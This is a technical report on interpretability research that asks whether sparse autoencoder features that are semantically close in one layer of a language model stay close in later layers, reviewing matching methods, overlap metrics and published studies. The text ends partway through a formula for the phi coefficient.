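# Persistence of semantic neighbourhoods across layers in sparse autoencoder features of a language model

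## Features, dictionaries and layers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them have a recognisable meaning. For instance, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and another that is active on discussions of neuroscience. An SAE's full set of features is its dictionary. Features that point in similar directions within a dictionary often have related meanings. But a language model has many layers, and each layer normally has its own dictionary. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) inspected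 the dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and reported that the closeness in meaning between neighbouring features "often persists across layers". This report examines whether that is true in general and what would count as evidence for it.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is cheap to experiment on, and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. The vector then passes through the layers in order. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on.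 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the rule for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state after attention has made its addition. In words: new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. The name and the picture come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the state after any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Information therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information to clear space, by writing the negative of what they read.

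They also pointed out that the individual entries of the vector have no special meaning. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So it makes little sense to ask what entry 317 of the stream means. Researchers have to look for meaningful directions instead, which can point anywhere in the space.

The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers apply to the input of each part. Gemma 2 also normalises each part's output but still adds the result to the stream, as the model diagram in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) shows.

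### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents many more concepts than its state has dimensions by giving them directions nearly at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. If it is right, a state vector is a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set, and the SAE's task is to recover that set.

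An SAE attempts this in two steps. Given a state $x$, an encoder computes one number for each feature, the feature's activation, and a decoder then adds up the feature directions in those amounts:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most activations to zero, the $b$ terms are constant offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

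A toy dictionary for states with three entries has a "tea" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), a "coffee" feature with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and an "invoice" feature with direction (0, 0, 1). If tea has activation 5, invoice has 2 and coffee has 0, the reconstruction is (3, 4, 2), ignoring the offset. The coffee direction is also quite close to the direction of that state, but the encoder's weights are separate from the decoder's, so the encoder can activate tea and leave coffee at zero.

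Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity small. In the form that Lieberum and colleagues use, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the active features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the loss. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead of their number, which also shrinks activations that should be large.

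Most dictionaries in current use apply one of two versions of the rule $\sigma$. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, keeps activations above it and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the K largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty term. Suppose the encoder of the toy dictionary produces 5 for tea, 0.4 for coffee and 2 for invoice before $\sigma$ is applied. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 would keep tea and invoice, while TopK with K = 1 would keep only tea.

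Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's states. An analysis of an SAE's features cannot cover what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Qian and Scherrer (2026) state this limit for their own experiments in *Language Defaults Before Content*.

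A feature can thus be viewed in two ways, which *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) calls the encoder view and the decoder view. The encoder view describes which inputs activate the feature and how strongly, while the decoder view describes where its direction lies among the other directions. A claim about semantic neighbourhoods needs both, because it means that features close together in the decoder view are also activated by related inputs.

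(Usage varies in the literature. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. In what follows a feature is always the learned direction, together with the rule for when it is active.)

### Why feature 500 has no counterpart by default

Developers normally train a separate SAE for every layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does this for seven models, and the other large open collections take the same approach. Each SAE starts from random weights and is trained only on the states of its own layer, so nothing in the training ties one dictionary to the next. The numbering of features is also arbitrary, because shuffling the decoder's columns and reordering the encoder to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Feature 500 in layer 10 therefore has no built-in link to feature 500 in layer 11, and one may be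 about tea while the other is about closing brackets in code.

Some designs avoid the problem by training a single dictionary on several layers at once. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* takes this approach because, according to its abstract, separate training makes it hard to follow information from layer to layer. With ordinary SAEs, a researcher has to pair a feature with its closest counterpart in the other layer after training. Researchers can base this pairing, called a match, on the two SAEs' weights or on their activations.

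### Closeness in direction

The usual measure of how close two features lie is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Tea and coffee in the toy dictionary both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Tea and invoice have cosine similarity 0, a right angle. Cosine similarity ignores length, which suits SAEs because developers usually fix every decoder direction at length 1.

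A feature's neighbourhood consists of the k features in the same dictionary with the highest cosine similarity to it. Every feature has a neighbourhood, even if no other feature is close to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 is remarkably high. But a dictionary holds many candidates, and the nearest of 65,000 random directions to a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.09 by chance.

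Cosine similarity can also compare features from different layers, provided that the two dictionaries describe the same space. Residual-stream dictionaries of one model do, because the stream has the same width at every layer, but other dictionaries may not. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) could not compare Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries, which have 2,048 dimensions, with its residual-stream dictionaries, which have 2,304.

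### Closeness in meaning

Researchers judge whether two features are semantically close by using explanations, text that activates both features, or their own reading. The angle between the features is not enough to establish this by itself.

An explanation is a short description of a feature, written by a language model. *Qwen-Scope* describes collecting passages that strongly activate the feature, giving them to a capable model and asking it what pattern they share. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also show the model passages that don't activate the feature. They then test the explanation by giving it to a model with a shuffled list of passages and asking which ones activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well a description fitted the activating text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit).

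To compare two explanations automatically, researchers convert each into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and compute the cosine similarity of the vectors. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, offers a search of this kind, which Yan and colleagues used to find the features that belong to a given concept. This cosine similarity compares descriptions, whereas the one in the previous section compares decoder directions. Testing whether neighbours have related meanings involves comparing the two similarities. Explanations are not always reliable, and their errors directly affect the results of such a test.

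Shared activating text can be measured without describing the features. The method is to run a corpus through the SAE and count how often two features are active on the same tokens or in the same passages. The choice between tokens and passages matters a good deal. A tea feature and a coffee feature are plainly related, but they may never be active on the same token, and an SAE trained with a penalty on each active feature is discouraged from activating both at once. Counting by passage would probably reveal the relation.

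In human reading, a person looks at the passages for both features and decides whether they match. It is the most flexible method, and a reader may notice that two features share a word but not a sense. It is also slow. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so with 65,536 features in each, there are about 1.7 million features to read before comparing any pairs.

### Two kinds of persistence

The claim that semantic closeness persists across layers can mean different things. One is feature persistence, where a feature in one layer has a good match in a later layer, much as an accountant may still work for a company after it moves to a new building.

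Now suppose that Ben and Carla, who sat next to Anna before the move, sit next to her again afterwards. This corresponds to neighbourhood persistence, where features that are neighbours in one layer have matches that are neighbours in the later layer. Neighbourhood overlap measures this as the share of a feature's k neighbours whose matches are among the k neighbours of the feature's own match.

Features can persist from one layer to the next while their neighbours change. Directions that do not change at all keep their angles to one another, but matches are rarely that exact. A match with a cosine similarity of 0.7 is about 45 degrees from the original, which leaves ample room for new neighbours. Finding good matches for most features therefore measures only feature persistence, and the persistence of neighbourhoods has to be measured separately.

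### The dictionaries that researchers use

Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of compute, so most work on this question relies on a few public collections. Joseph Bloom released the oldest one in wide use, which covers GPT-2 small, in 2024 with the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. It has 12 dictionaries trained on 300 million tokens of web text (model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*), each with 24,576 features (Neuronpedia, *0-RES-JB*).

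Gemma Scope is far bigger. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs, each trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. For Gemma 2 2B, it has residual-stream dictionaries of two sizes at every layer. The largest dictionaries, with about a million features, exist only at layers 5, 12 and 19. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, covering four places in each of the model's 32 layers, with two sizes at each place.

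| Model | Layers | Features per residual-stream dictionary, at every layer | Activation rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 24,576 | ReLU (negative values become zero) | *GPT2 Small SAEs* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 16,000 or 131,000 | JumpReLU | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training | He and colleagues |
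| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16,000 or 256,000 | JumpReLU | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 64,000 | TopK | *Qwen-Scope* |

The same layer number can refer to different points in the model, depending on the collection. The GPT-2 small dictionary for layer 0 describes the residual stream before that layer adds its output, while the layer 0 dictionaries in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope describe it afterwards.

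The newer releases are already in use. Qian and Scherrer worked with Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope side by side. Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has residual-stream dictionaries with 16,000 and 256,000 features. Four layers, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, have a wider choice of dictionaries, with up to a million features. Only these four have crosscoders (dictionaries trained jointly on several layers) and repeat runs from different random seeds. Google recommends the four-layer set for most purposes on its *gemma scope 2 4b it* page.

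That advice does not help with comparisons between adjacent layers, since the four layers in Gemma 3 4B are 9, 17, 22 and 29. Following a neighbourhood one layer at a time requires the every-layer set, which has no repeat runs to show how much of a change is due to the seed. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether there are persistent features that can be matched across adjacent layers.

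## What would keep neighbours together from layer to layer

Even if someone solved that problem and found a good match in layer 11 for every feature in layer 10, this would show only that features persist. Simple geometry shows how far neighbourhood persistence can differ from feature persistence.

### Neighbourhood overlap and its chance level

Let $N_k(i)$ be the set of the k nearest neighbours of feature $i$ in the first dictionary. Let $m(i)$ be the match of $i$ in the second dictionary, and let $N'_k(m(i))$ be the k nearest neighbours of that match. The neighbourhood overlap of feature $i$ is

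$$O_k(i) = \frac{\left|\{\, j \in N_k(i) : m(j) \in N'_k(m(i)) \,\}\right|}{k}.$$

If four of feature $i$'s ten neighbours have matches that are neighbours of $i$'s match, the overlap is 0.4. Averaging the overlap over all features gives one figure for the pair of layers. No feature counts as its own neighbour, so a neighbour with the same match as $i$ adds nothing to the count.

If the neighbours' matches fell at random among the other $F-1$ features of the second dictionary, each would land in the right neighbourhood with probability $k/(F-1)$. For $k = 10$ and a dictionary of 16,384 features, this chance level is 10/16,383, or about 0.0006. An overlap of 0.05 would be about 80 times the chance level, but only one neighbour in twenty would have stayed.

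The way features are matched across layers can also create some of the overlap between neighbourhoods. Some methods, such as SAE Match, pair features by comparing weights. If two features in layer 10 point in nearly the same direction, the layer 11 features closest to them will probably be close to each other too. Matching by activations avoids this problem because it does not use directions.

### Two examples in the plane

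Take three features A, B and C in a plane, at 0, 30 and 90 degrees, and let k = 1. The table shows two ways they might change by the next layer.

| | A | B | C | Cosine of each feature with its old direction | Nearest neighbour of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0° | 30° | 90° | – | A, at 30° |
| All rotate by 90° | 90° | 120° | 180° | 0 | A, at 30° |
| Each moves by 18° | −18° | 48° | 72° | 0.95 | C, at 24° |

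After the rotation, every feature is at a right angle to its old direction, but all three keep their nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 1. A researcher who matched features by direction would miss this. The new A points exactly where C used to point, so they would pair old C with new A at a cosine similarity of 1. They would need to compare activations to find the correct pairs.

In the last row, matching by direction pairs all three features correctly, each at a cosine similarity of 0.95, which most researchers would regard as excellent feature persistence. But B has turned one way while A and C have turned the other, so B is now 66 degrees from A and only 24 from C. Its nearest neighbour has changed, and its overlap is 0. Feature persistence doesn't imply neighbourhood persistence, or the reverse.

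Neighbours can also change when no feature moves. Suppose the second dictionary has a feature D at 10 degrees, with no counterpart in the first. D is then the nearest neighbour of both A and B, so the overlap for each falls to 0.

### How far two neighbours can drift apart

Angles between directions obey the triangle inequality: going from one direction to another by way of a third is never shorter than going straight there. If two features are at an angle $\theta$, and their matches lie at angles $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ from them, the angle $\theta'$ between the matches satisfies

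$$\theta' \le \theta + \delta_i + \delta_j.$$

Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are 45.6 degrees apart. If each has a match with a cosine similarity of 0.95, each match is 18.2 degrees from its original. The two matches can then be anywhere from 45.6 − 18.2 − 18.2 = 9.2 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.99) to 45.6 + 18.2 + 18.2 = 82 degrees apart (about 0.14). Close matches therefore don't guarantee that neighbours stay close. Even if each match has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to its original, the pair's similarity can fall from 0.7 to 0.47.

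The worst case occurs only if the two features move directly away from each other. If each feature instead drifts in a random direction, the expected cosine similarity of the pair is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.63, because random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular to everything else. All the other cosine similarities shrink by the same factor, and the random parts disturb them by only about 0.01. Most clear neighbours would remain neighbours, and only near-ties would change order. So whether neighbourhoods persist depends on whether related features drift together, apart or independently, which the quality of the matches does not measure.

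### Reasons to expect persistence and reasons to expect change

The residual stream is the main reason to expect neighbourhoods to persist, since a direction present at layer 10 is still there at layer 11 unless something cancels it. SAEs trained on the two layers therefore reconstruct mostly the same content and should learn many of the same directions, and the angles between those shared directions are the same at both layers.

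Features can also keep their neighbours when their directions change, provided the directions change together. If a single rotation maps every old direction to its new one, all angles stay the same, as in the first example above. A linear map that roughly preserves angles will also roughly preserve neighbourhoods.

Not every linear map between layers preserves nearest neighbours. Suppose three feature directions A, B and C lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. Stretching the plane threefold along the vertical axis moves B to 60 degrees and leaves A and C in place, so B's nearest neighbour changes from A to C. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) describes nearest-neighbour overlap as invariant to global linear transformations, which is too strong. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) correctly states that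 rotations and reflections preserve overlap based on ordinary distance, but an arbitrary linear map may not.

Stretching is a realistic possibility. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the states of transformers vary much more along one direction than along any other. In Jamba2, which alternates attention layers with layers of a different design called Mamba, this direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that followed. These results show that a layer can change the shape of the space considerably, but they were measured on whole states, and the directions in a dictionary need not stretch in the same way.

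Neighbourhoods may also change because layers add new information. The next dictionary needs features for it, and these may lie among the old ones, as D did. A layer can also relay a feature, reading it along one direction and writing it along another. Tea and coffee remain neighbours if the layer relays all the drinks features in the same way, but they may not if it relays only tea.

*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) reports evidence that feature directions change with depth. In a 36-layer model, features from the dictionaries of layers 0 and 2 were strongly active on early states, much less active on middle states, and partly active again near the output. The study concludes that feature directions are highly local in depth. This is evidence against features persisting across many layers, but as the rotation example shows, their neighbourhoods could still persist. They could also persist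 despite the drift in feature directions that researchers have measured with dictionaries trained on all layers at once.

### Why related features lie close together at all

These arguments assume that related features are neighbours in the first place. The superposition hypothesis explains how a layer can carry more features than it has dimensions, and therefore why SAEs need such large dictionaries, but it doesn't explain why related features should be close together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a method limited to one direction per dimension would have too few directions to give each feature its own. But any large set of nearly perpendicular directions would let a layer carry that many features, even one that placed tea closer to closing brackets than to coffee.

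Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, develops this point with a thought experiment in its post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. Someone has to build a working copy of a model's internal space from a list of 100 million perfectly described features. They are also told that each state is a sum of the features relevant to the input, and that the feature directions can go anywhere as long as they are nearly perpendicular. According to the post, a model could make less use of this copy than of the original, because the placement of the features also carries information. Providing the decoder matrix would fix the copy but would not explain the space, since nobody understands what the matrix contains.

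The post's best evidence is that the features for days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and so do the features for months. The days could be close together because they occur in similar texts, but that doesn't explain their order. The post also cites two-dimensional maps of dictionaries, which show a great deal of structure, whereas arbitrary placement would look like random scatter. Its remaining evidence is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several specific features in place of one general feature. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their dictionary of a million features and eleven in their dictionary of 34 million. Such features are close to the original in both direction and meaning.

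*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) gives each feature a score, called nonlocality, to measure how abstract its meaning is. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the model that Yan and colleagues inspected, the score varies smoothly with the geometry of the decoder directions. The ranking of features by this score stayed much the same across text from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and Python code, so it is not specific to one corpus.

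It is fairly clear, then, that placement is not arbitrary, but the reason is much less clear. Apollo Research suggests one possibility. Sentences about blue boats resemble sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats, so any sensible way of representing sentences by meaning will contain clusters. An SAE may find these clusters without finding the units that the model computes with. If so, two layers could have similar neighbourhoods simply because both process the same texts. The neighbourhoods would really persist, but this would not show that the model carries an arrangement of features forward.

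### Neighbourhoods of inputs

Researchers have measured neighbourhood overlap many times, but for inputs rather than features. This is easier, because a photograph or a sentence is the same input at every layer and needs no matching. One records the model's state for each input at two layers and asks how many of an input's k nearest neighbours the layers have in common. Doimo writes the average over N inputs as

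$$\chi_k^{l,l'} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{k}\sum_j A^{l}_{ij}\,A^{l'}_{ij},$$

where $A^l_{ij}$ is 1 if input $j$ is among the k nearest neighbours of input $i$ at layer $l$, and 0 if it is not.

The measure appeared in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), which applied it to ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. Doimo reports results for 90,000 photographs in 300 classes, with k = 30. The first step reshuffles the neighbourhoods almost completely, with an overlap of about 0.2. From there to layer 142, the overlap between consecutive layers is about 0.95. It then drops to 0.55 in a single layer, as photographs of the same class begin to group together, and to 0.31 at the final pooling step.

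Even when the overlap between adjacent layers is 0.95, small losses accumulate. In the middle of ResNet-152, half of an image's neighbours change within 20 to 30 layers. (If each layer permanently replaced a random 5%, this would take about 14 layers, so some neighbours must last longer than others or return after leaving.) Up to layer 142, an image has almost none of the neighbours that it will have at the output. High overlap between adjacent layers therefore doesn't imply high overlap across the whole model, and a claim that closeness "persists across layers" should specify which one it is about.

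In the same network, overlap can also be misleading. By layer 34, a few photographs have become hubs, meaning that they are neighbours of a huge number of others. One appears in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbourhoods. Most hubs are plain images, such as a blob on a uniform background. Two layers with the same hubs will have a high overlap even if their other neighbours are all different. The formula for the chance level assumes that every point is equally likely to be a neighbour, so it gives too low a value when there are hubs. A fairer baseline would compare one feature's neighbours with those of the match of another feature chosen at random. Dictionaries may also have hubs, so a study of features would need this baseline.

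Transformers show a similar pattern of change and stability. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied transformers trained on proteins and on images. In the protein models, the neighbourhood overlap between consecutive layers was about 0.5 for the first 40% of the depth. In the larger protein models, it then rose above 0.9 before the neighbourhoods changed again near the output. In the image models, the overlap rose from about 0.7 to about 0.9, and the neighbourhoods also changed again near the output.

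In the protein models, neighbourhoods were also most meaningful in the stable layers. Valeriani and colleagues measured the share of a protein's neighbours that were remote relatives, which have a common ancestor but very different sequences. This share rose to about 0.8 in the stable layers and fell to 0.4 in the last one. Their analysis of text models, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 70B, was only preliminary. In the Llama model, a film review's neighbours best matched its sentiment at an intermediate layer rather than the last.

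In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have 32 layers. They represented each prompt by the state at its last token and connected it to its four nearest neighbours at every layer. They then recorded the layer at which each loop in the resulting network (a closed chain of prompts around a gap) formed and the layer at which it broke up. Most loops in the early layers were short-lived, which indicates that the prompts were rearranging rapidly. Loops that formed in the middle layers tended to last, and the prompts rearranged again in the final two or three layers.

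A lasting loop is weaker evidence than a high overlap, because a loop can persist while some of its members change. But the phases appear to reflect how the models work. When Gardinazzi and colleagues removed blocks of five early layers, accuracy on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell almost to that of guessing. Removing blocks just after the middle made little difference, while removing the last few layers lowered accuracy again.

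Layers far apart in a language model share few of a text's nearest neighbours. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, computed neighbour overlap for 24 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, using 2,048 web texts and k = 10. In one example they describe, an announcement about a series on ice climbing, the text's ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B included none of its ten at layer 30. Yet seven of the ten at layer 10 were also neighbours at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a model from a different company, and six of the ten at layer 30 were also neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma.

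For every pair of models, neighbourhoods were more similar between layers at similar relative depths than between layers at different depths, and a statistical test that allowed for the dependence between nearby layers confirmed this. Independently trained models therefore go through much the same sequence of changes in neighbourhoods, so the changes are not noise. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the same for individual tokens. On 10,000 tokens of educational web text, neighbourhoods changed markedly with depth, but the changes were similar at corresponding depths in Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which has no attention.

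The ice-climbing text also shows that two states can be close even when their texts differ in meaning. Many of its neighbours at layer 10 had little to do with climbing, and Wolfram and Schein noticed that many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

These results about inputs are limited evidence about features, because a state is a sum of many features, and an input's neighbours can change while every feature direction stays the same. In the toy dictionary of tea, coffee and invoice, take a text about a bill for tea, with tea at activation 5 and invoice at 1. Its state has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with that of a text purely about coffee and 0.20 with that of a text purely about invoices. If a later layer reverses the two activations, the similarities become 0.19 and 0.98, so the text changes neighbours although the dictionary is the same. Features can also change their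 angles to one another with little effect on which inputs are close, if few inputs activate them. The work on inputs makes it reasonable to expect feature neighbourhoods to be stable in the middle layers and to change more in the early and late ones, but only a comparison of dictionaries can show whether they do.

### Comparing the arrangement of paired features

The nearest thing to such a comparison comes from research on whether different models learn similar features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features from two models and then asked whether the paired features had the same arrangement in both. Their procedure has four steps:

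1. Run the same text through both models and pair each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
2. Discard doubtful pairs, such as those that are active mainly on punctuation, have no top token in common, or share a partner with another pair.
3. Put the decoder directions of both dictionaries in the same order, so that row 1 of one matrix is the partner of row 1 of the other, and compare the two arrangements.
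4. Repeat the comparison with random pairs to obtain a baseline.

They compared the spaces using two scores that do not change if one of the spaces rotates. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions and then measures how well linear combinations from one set correlate with linear combinations from the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features in one dictionary, makes the same list for their partners, and computes the rank correlation of the two lists. When all decoder directions have length 1, ranking by distance is equivalent to ranking by cosine similarity, so RSA bears more directly on whether neighbourhoods persist.

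Lan and colleagues compared layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B and obtained an SVCCA of 0.70 (0.009 for random pairs) but an RSA of only 0.195 (0.0004 for random pairs). Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the same two models in *Semantic Convergence* and found SVCCA values of up to 0.73 and RSA values of up to 0.22. Both studies found the highest scores in the middle layers, where the hidden states of many models are also most stable.

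Neither SVCCA nor RSA is enough to tell whether neighbours stay together. SVCCA is largely unaffected by linear maps, including the stretch that gave B a new nearest neighbour, so it can be high when neighbourhoods have changed. RSA can be low even when neighbourhoods are preserved, because it depends almost entirely on distances between unrelated features. Among 3,000 features there are about 4.5 million pairs, and with k = 10 fewer than 1% of them are neighbours. The distances between unrelated features are all close to a right angle and may vary for trivial reasons. An RSA of 0.2 is therefore compatible with either well-preserved or badly preserved neighbourhoods.

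Results for groups of related features are more informative. Lan and colleagues selected features by topic and compared layer 3 of Pythia-70m, a very small open model, with layer 5 of the larger Pythia-160m. The 24 pairs of emotion features had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 when they shuffled the pairings within the group, and the 228 pairs of time features had 0.59 against 0.05. This suggests that the internal arrangement of these groups is partly shared between the two models. Country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that could have been due to chance.

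The same studies include cases where features matched well but were not arranged alike. Lan and colleagues note that a set of pairs with a mean activation correlation of around 0.6 can have an SVCCA of only about 0.03. Son and colleagues found some of their highest activation correlations for layer 22 of the smaller Gemma and layer 39 of the larger one, but the SVCCA scores at layer 39 averaged 0.37, about half the peak.

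One can also apply the procedure to two layers of a single model, by running the text once and pairing the features of, say, layer 10 with those of layer 11. Lan and colleagues did this in an appendix for Pythia-70m, again with SVCCA and RSA. Using dictionaries trained on 8.2 billion tokens, they found notable similarity between the middle and later layers and little between layers 1 and 5. With dictionaries trained on 100 million tokens, some pairs of middle and later layers had almost no similarity, while layers 1 and 5 had a moderate to high score. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the dictionaries.

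They also trained two sets of dictionaries on those 100 million tokens, using different seeds. A dictionary compared with itself has an SVCCA of 1, but two dictionaries for the same layer with different seeds averaged only 0.376. A similar score between two layers would therefore not be evidence that anything had changed from one layer to the other.

A further control helps test whether neighbourhoods might merely reflect the text. Lan and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights outside its embedding layer and compared them with dictionaries for the real model. The similarity scores were very low, which suggests that the similarities elsewhere depend on what the models have learned. The control is not conclusive, because only about 1% of the feature pairs passed the filters.

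The filters are a general limitation. In the main experiments, they typically left about 20% of the pairs, and many of the features they removed had no good counterpart. Those features would lower the overlap by leaving a neighbourhood or entering one. A high score for the remaining pairs therefore describes only how the well-matched features in the dictionary are arranged.

No published study appears to have computed neighbourhood overlap for SAE dictionaries across the layers of a language model. Yan and colleagues based their claim on visual exploration. The closest method is in the appendix by Lan and colleagues, which compares whole arrangements instead of counting shared neighbours. Computing the overlap would take little compute, since finding all the neighbours in a dictionary of 16,384 features requires about 134 million cosine similarities. The SAE decoder weights for every layer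 of Gemma 2 2B are public.

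## Inspecting neighbourhoods within a layer and layer by layer

Closeness in meaning can persist across layers only if neighbouring features within a layer have related meanings. Most of the evidence on this comes from single layers, and it is more mixed than the best-known examples suggest. Yan and colleagues inspected neighbourhoods at every layer of a model and based their claim about persistence on what they saw.

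### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known examples come from Templeton and colleagues, who examined the neighbours of selected features in Claude 3 Sonnet, measuring closeness by cosine similarity. The features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature included ones for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were further away, and features for tourist attractions with no link to California, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. They concluded that the distance between decoder directions roughly reflects how related two concepts are.

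They also examined the neighbourhood around an immunology feature, which included groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines. A group about immunity in law and social life was in the same neighbourhood but well apart from these. Immunity from prosecution and immunity from measles are somewhat related in meaning, but their most obvious link is the shared word. In a third neighbourhood, around a feature for inner conflict, features about balancing trade-offs were near features about opposing legal principles and some way from features about guilt and reluctance.

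A feature's neighbours also depend on the size of the dictionary. The single San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary splits into two in a middle one with about 4 million features, and into eleven in their largest. If those eleven are closer to one another than to any other feature, then with k = 10 each one's neighbourhood consists entirely of the other ten. In the smallest dictionary, the single San Francisco feature must have neighbours that represent other things. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features in this region that the smallest one lacks. Comparing neighbourhoods between layers therefore requires dictionaries of the same size.

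These 2024 observations cover one layer, halfway through the model. Templeton and colleagues chose the three neighbourhoods as illustrations and didn't count how many neighbours were unrelated, so the examples show that meaningful neighbourhoods exist but not how common they are.

### Do neighbouring features appear in the same texts?

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, replaced reading with counting. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of the 16,000 features in a layer 12 dictionary were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then tried five measures of how strongly two features tend to occur in the same blocks. The one that agreed best with the geometry was the phi coefficient:

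$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}\,m_{00} - m_{10}\,m_{01}}{\sqrt{m_{1\cdot}\;m_{0\cdot}\;m_{\cdot 1}\;m_{\cdot 0}}}$$

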